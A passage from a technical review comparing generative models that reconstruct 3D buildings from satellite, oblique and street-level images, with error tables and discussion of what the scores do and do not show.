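| Any2Building | 38.9 | 62.8% | 12.6 |

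For a building 30 metres long, 15 wide and 10 high, the radius is about 17.5 metres. Any2Building's average error would then be about 70 centimetres, and those of TRELLIS and SAM 3D about a metre. The F-score tolerance would be 35 centimetres. TRELLIS.2, though newer, did worse than TRELLIS on every measure of shape accuracy.

Hou and colleagues trained all three general models further on their building data before scoring them, with 200,000 updates for each stage of each model. They give no scores from before that training, so we can't tell from the table how well the models work on buildings as downloaded, or how much the extra data helped.

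All four generators trained on the same collection of pictures, so Any2Building's lead doesn't come from more pictures either. Part of the lead comes from learning related tasks at the same time, such as completing a building from a partial laser scan. A version trained on pictures alone had an F-score of 57.4%, so the other tasks account for about 40% of the lead over TRELLIS. The rest presumably comes from the network's design.

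Much of the remaining error seems to come from not knowing the building's height. In another test, Hou and colleagues gave Any2Building a plain block with the true height along with the picture. The model's Chamfer distance fell by more than half, to 17.2, and its F-score rose to 78.6%. Height doesn't explain the whole gain, because the block also supplied the building's outline or overall extent, and the pictures in this test had no background.

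The low PSNR scores are unsurprising, because an overhead picture hardly shows the walls. Any2Building covers the walls with façades that an image generator draws from a description of the building and the name of the city. These façades may look right for Montreal or Tokyo, but they are not reliable evidence of what the building's real windows look like.

### General models without building training

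The closest thing to a test of unmodified models is in *CityLift* (Gong, Feng and Wang, 2026), which compares several general models with its own system for turning one picture of a city block into separate buildings in the right places. The view is 30 to 40 degrees from the vertical, so the pictures show roofs and a good part of the walls. They are much closer to ordinary training renderings than satellite pictures are.

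They used three kinds of block: artificial ones they assembled from 3D assets, parts of a digital model of Shenzhen, and parts of a real town that other researchers had reconstructed from drone photographs. The table gives the Chamfer distance for whole blocks, in grid cells (lower is better).

| Model | Artificial blocks | Digital Shenzhen | Real town |
|---|---|---|---|
| CityLift | 1.08 | 1.58 | 1.53 |
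| Pixal3D | 2.62 | 2.07 | 2.01 |
| SAM 3D | 2.60 | 2.11 | 2.42 |
| 3D-Fixer | 2.83 | 2.51 | 2.19 |
| TRELLIS.2 | 3.33 | 2.81 | 3.67 |
| SceneGen | 4.97 | 8.02 | 5.80 |

On a block 100 metres wide, SAM 3D's error on the real town is nearly 4 metres and CityLift's is about 2.4 metres, if a cell is a 64th of the block's width, as in CityLift's grid. Neither is accurate enough for planning. SAM 3D made recognisable buildings but put some in the wrong place or facing the wrong way. TRELLIS.2 often got the heights wrong, which changed which buildings were taller than others. It was at a disadvantage because it had to build the whole block as one object, with all the buildings sharing one grid.

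The general models Pixal3D, SAM 3D and 3D-Fixer all had lower errors on the real town than on the artificial blocks. CityLift had trained on artificial blocks, and its lead over the best rival shrank from 58% on those to 24% on the real town. For single buildings in the real town, its lead was smaller still (1.63 cells against Pixal3D's 1.77), and Pixal3D had the better F-score. So a general generator can match a specialised one on the shape of a real building, and much of its difficulty is in arranging several buildings. However, the pictures of the town were rendered from the drone reconstruction, so the test doesn't show how the models handle haze, glare or parked cars.

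Gong and colleagues also measured one model before and after extra training on buildings. SceneGen, which generates several objects from one picture, had an error of 9.35 cells per building on the artificial blocks. Training it on CityLift's data cut the error by 59%, to 3.84. SAM 3D's error was only 2.76 without any such training, so the starting model mattered more than the specialised data in this case.

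Appearance can be misleading. They also had GPT-6-Astra score pictures of the Shenzhen blocks for layout, proportions, detail and consistency. TRELLIS.2 scored 77.6 out of 100, ahead of SAM 3D (72.8) and Pixal3D (69.5), although it had the largest measured error of the three.

### Photographs from the street

In street photographs, the roof is hidden, cars and trees often block the view, and the whole building rarely fits in the frame. SA-3DAO includes some large structures in natural photographs, but Chen and colleagues don't report a separate score for them.

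In *Oitijjo-3D*, Ope, Miah and colleagues (2025) tried to get round the problem by changing the input image. They started with Google Street View images of eight heritage sites in Bangladesh, including the Choto Sona Mosque and the Ahsan Manzil palace. An image generator redrew each site from 45 degrees above on a plain background, and a commercial image-to-3D service turned the new image into a mesh. The process took about 45 seconds per site.

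The redrawn picture is the kind of input a 3D generator expects, but the roof in it is largely the image generator's invention. Ope and colleagues describe the results as faithful and metrically coherent, but they measured only time and did not compare any of the models with a survey. They also mention faults in curved domes and fine ornament, which are much of what makes these buildings worth recording. This may be fine for a game or a virtual tour, but in a conservation record an invented roof is worse than a missing one, because a later user may not know it is invented.

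Researchers who specialise in city models more often start with a simple block model of a building whose size they already know. According to *SVI2LoD3* (2026), Pang and Biljecki (2022) used a single street-view image to add detail to such a model. This avoids having to estimate the building's dimensions from the photograph.

The best measured results from street-level photographs come from a model that takes many photographs of each city block, 256 in the test, with known camera poses. Noguchi and colleagues made it by training TRELLIS.2 further on photographs of Japanese city blocks, paired with architects' digital models of the buildings. The digital models contain no people or vehicles, so the network learns to leave them out.

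Their method addresses the resolution problem by building the scene in boxes 80 metres wide, then halving the box size three times. At each step, it adds noise to the coarser result and regenerates it with more detail. The coarse grid always has 64 cells per side, so the cells shrink along with the boxes. The scores are averages over three blocks kept out of training, and the F-score tolerance is 10 centimetres.

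| Box width | Coarse cell | Chamfer distance | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 1.25 m | 0.87 m | 0.25 |
| 40 m | 63 cm | 0.71 m | 0.30 |
| 20 m | 31 cm | 0.66 m | 0.35 |
| 10 m | 16 cm | 0.65 m | 0.37 |

Smaller cells raised the share of accurate surface by about half. But cells eight times smaller cut the average error by only 26%, and the last halving hardly changed it. The remaining error probably comes largely from surfaces that no photograph shows, since the scores cover whole buildings, including their roofs. When Noguchi and colleagues let each small box start from pure noise, the roof broke into fragments floating above the building. Starting from the coarser result kept the roof in place.

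Conventional methods that fit a surface to the photographs had errors of about 5 metres or more on the same blocks. This comparison somewhat favours the generator, because those methods aren't designed to reconstruct roofs that the photographs don't show.

This version learned from real photographs. Noguchi and colleagues also trained a general version entirely on synthetic scenes, mostly furnished rooms and houses, and tested it on photographs of a barn, a courthouse and a meeting room. In this test they scored only surfaces that the cameras had seen. With 16 photographs per scene, the version trained on synthetic scenes had an F-score of about 0.19, against 0.11 for the best other method. With 256, its score rose to 0.25, but the best conventional method, which fits the surface directly to the photographs, reached 0.37. All the scores are low because the tolerance was very strict, at most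 2.5 centimetres. Synthetic training was therefore enough to beat the alternatives on real buildings when photographs were scarce, but not when there were plenty.
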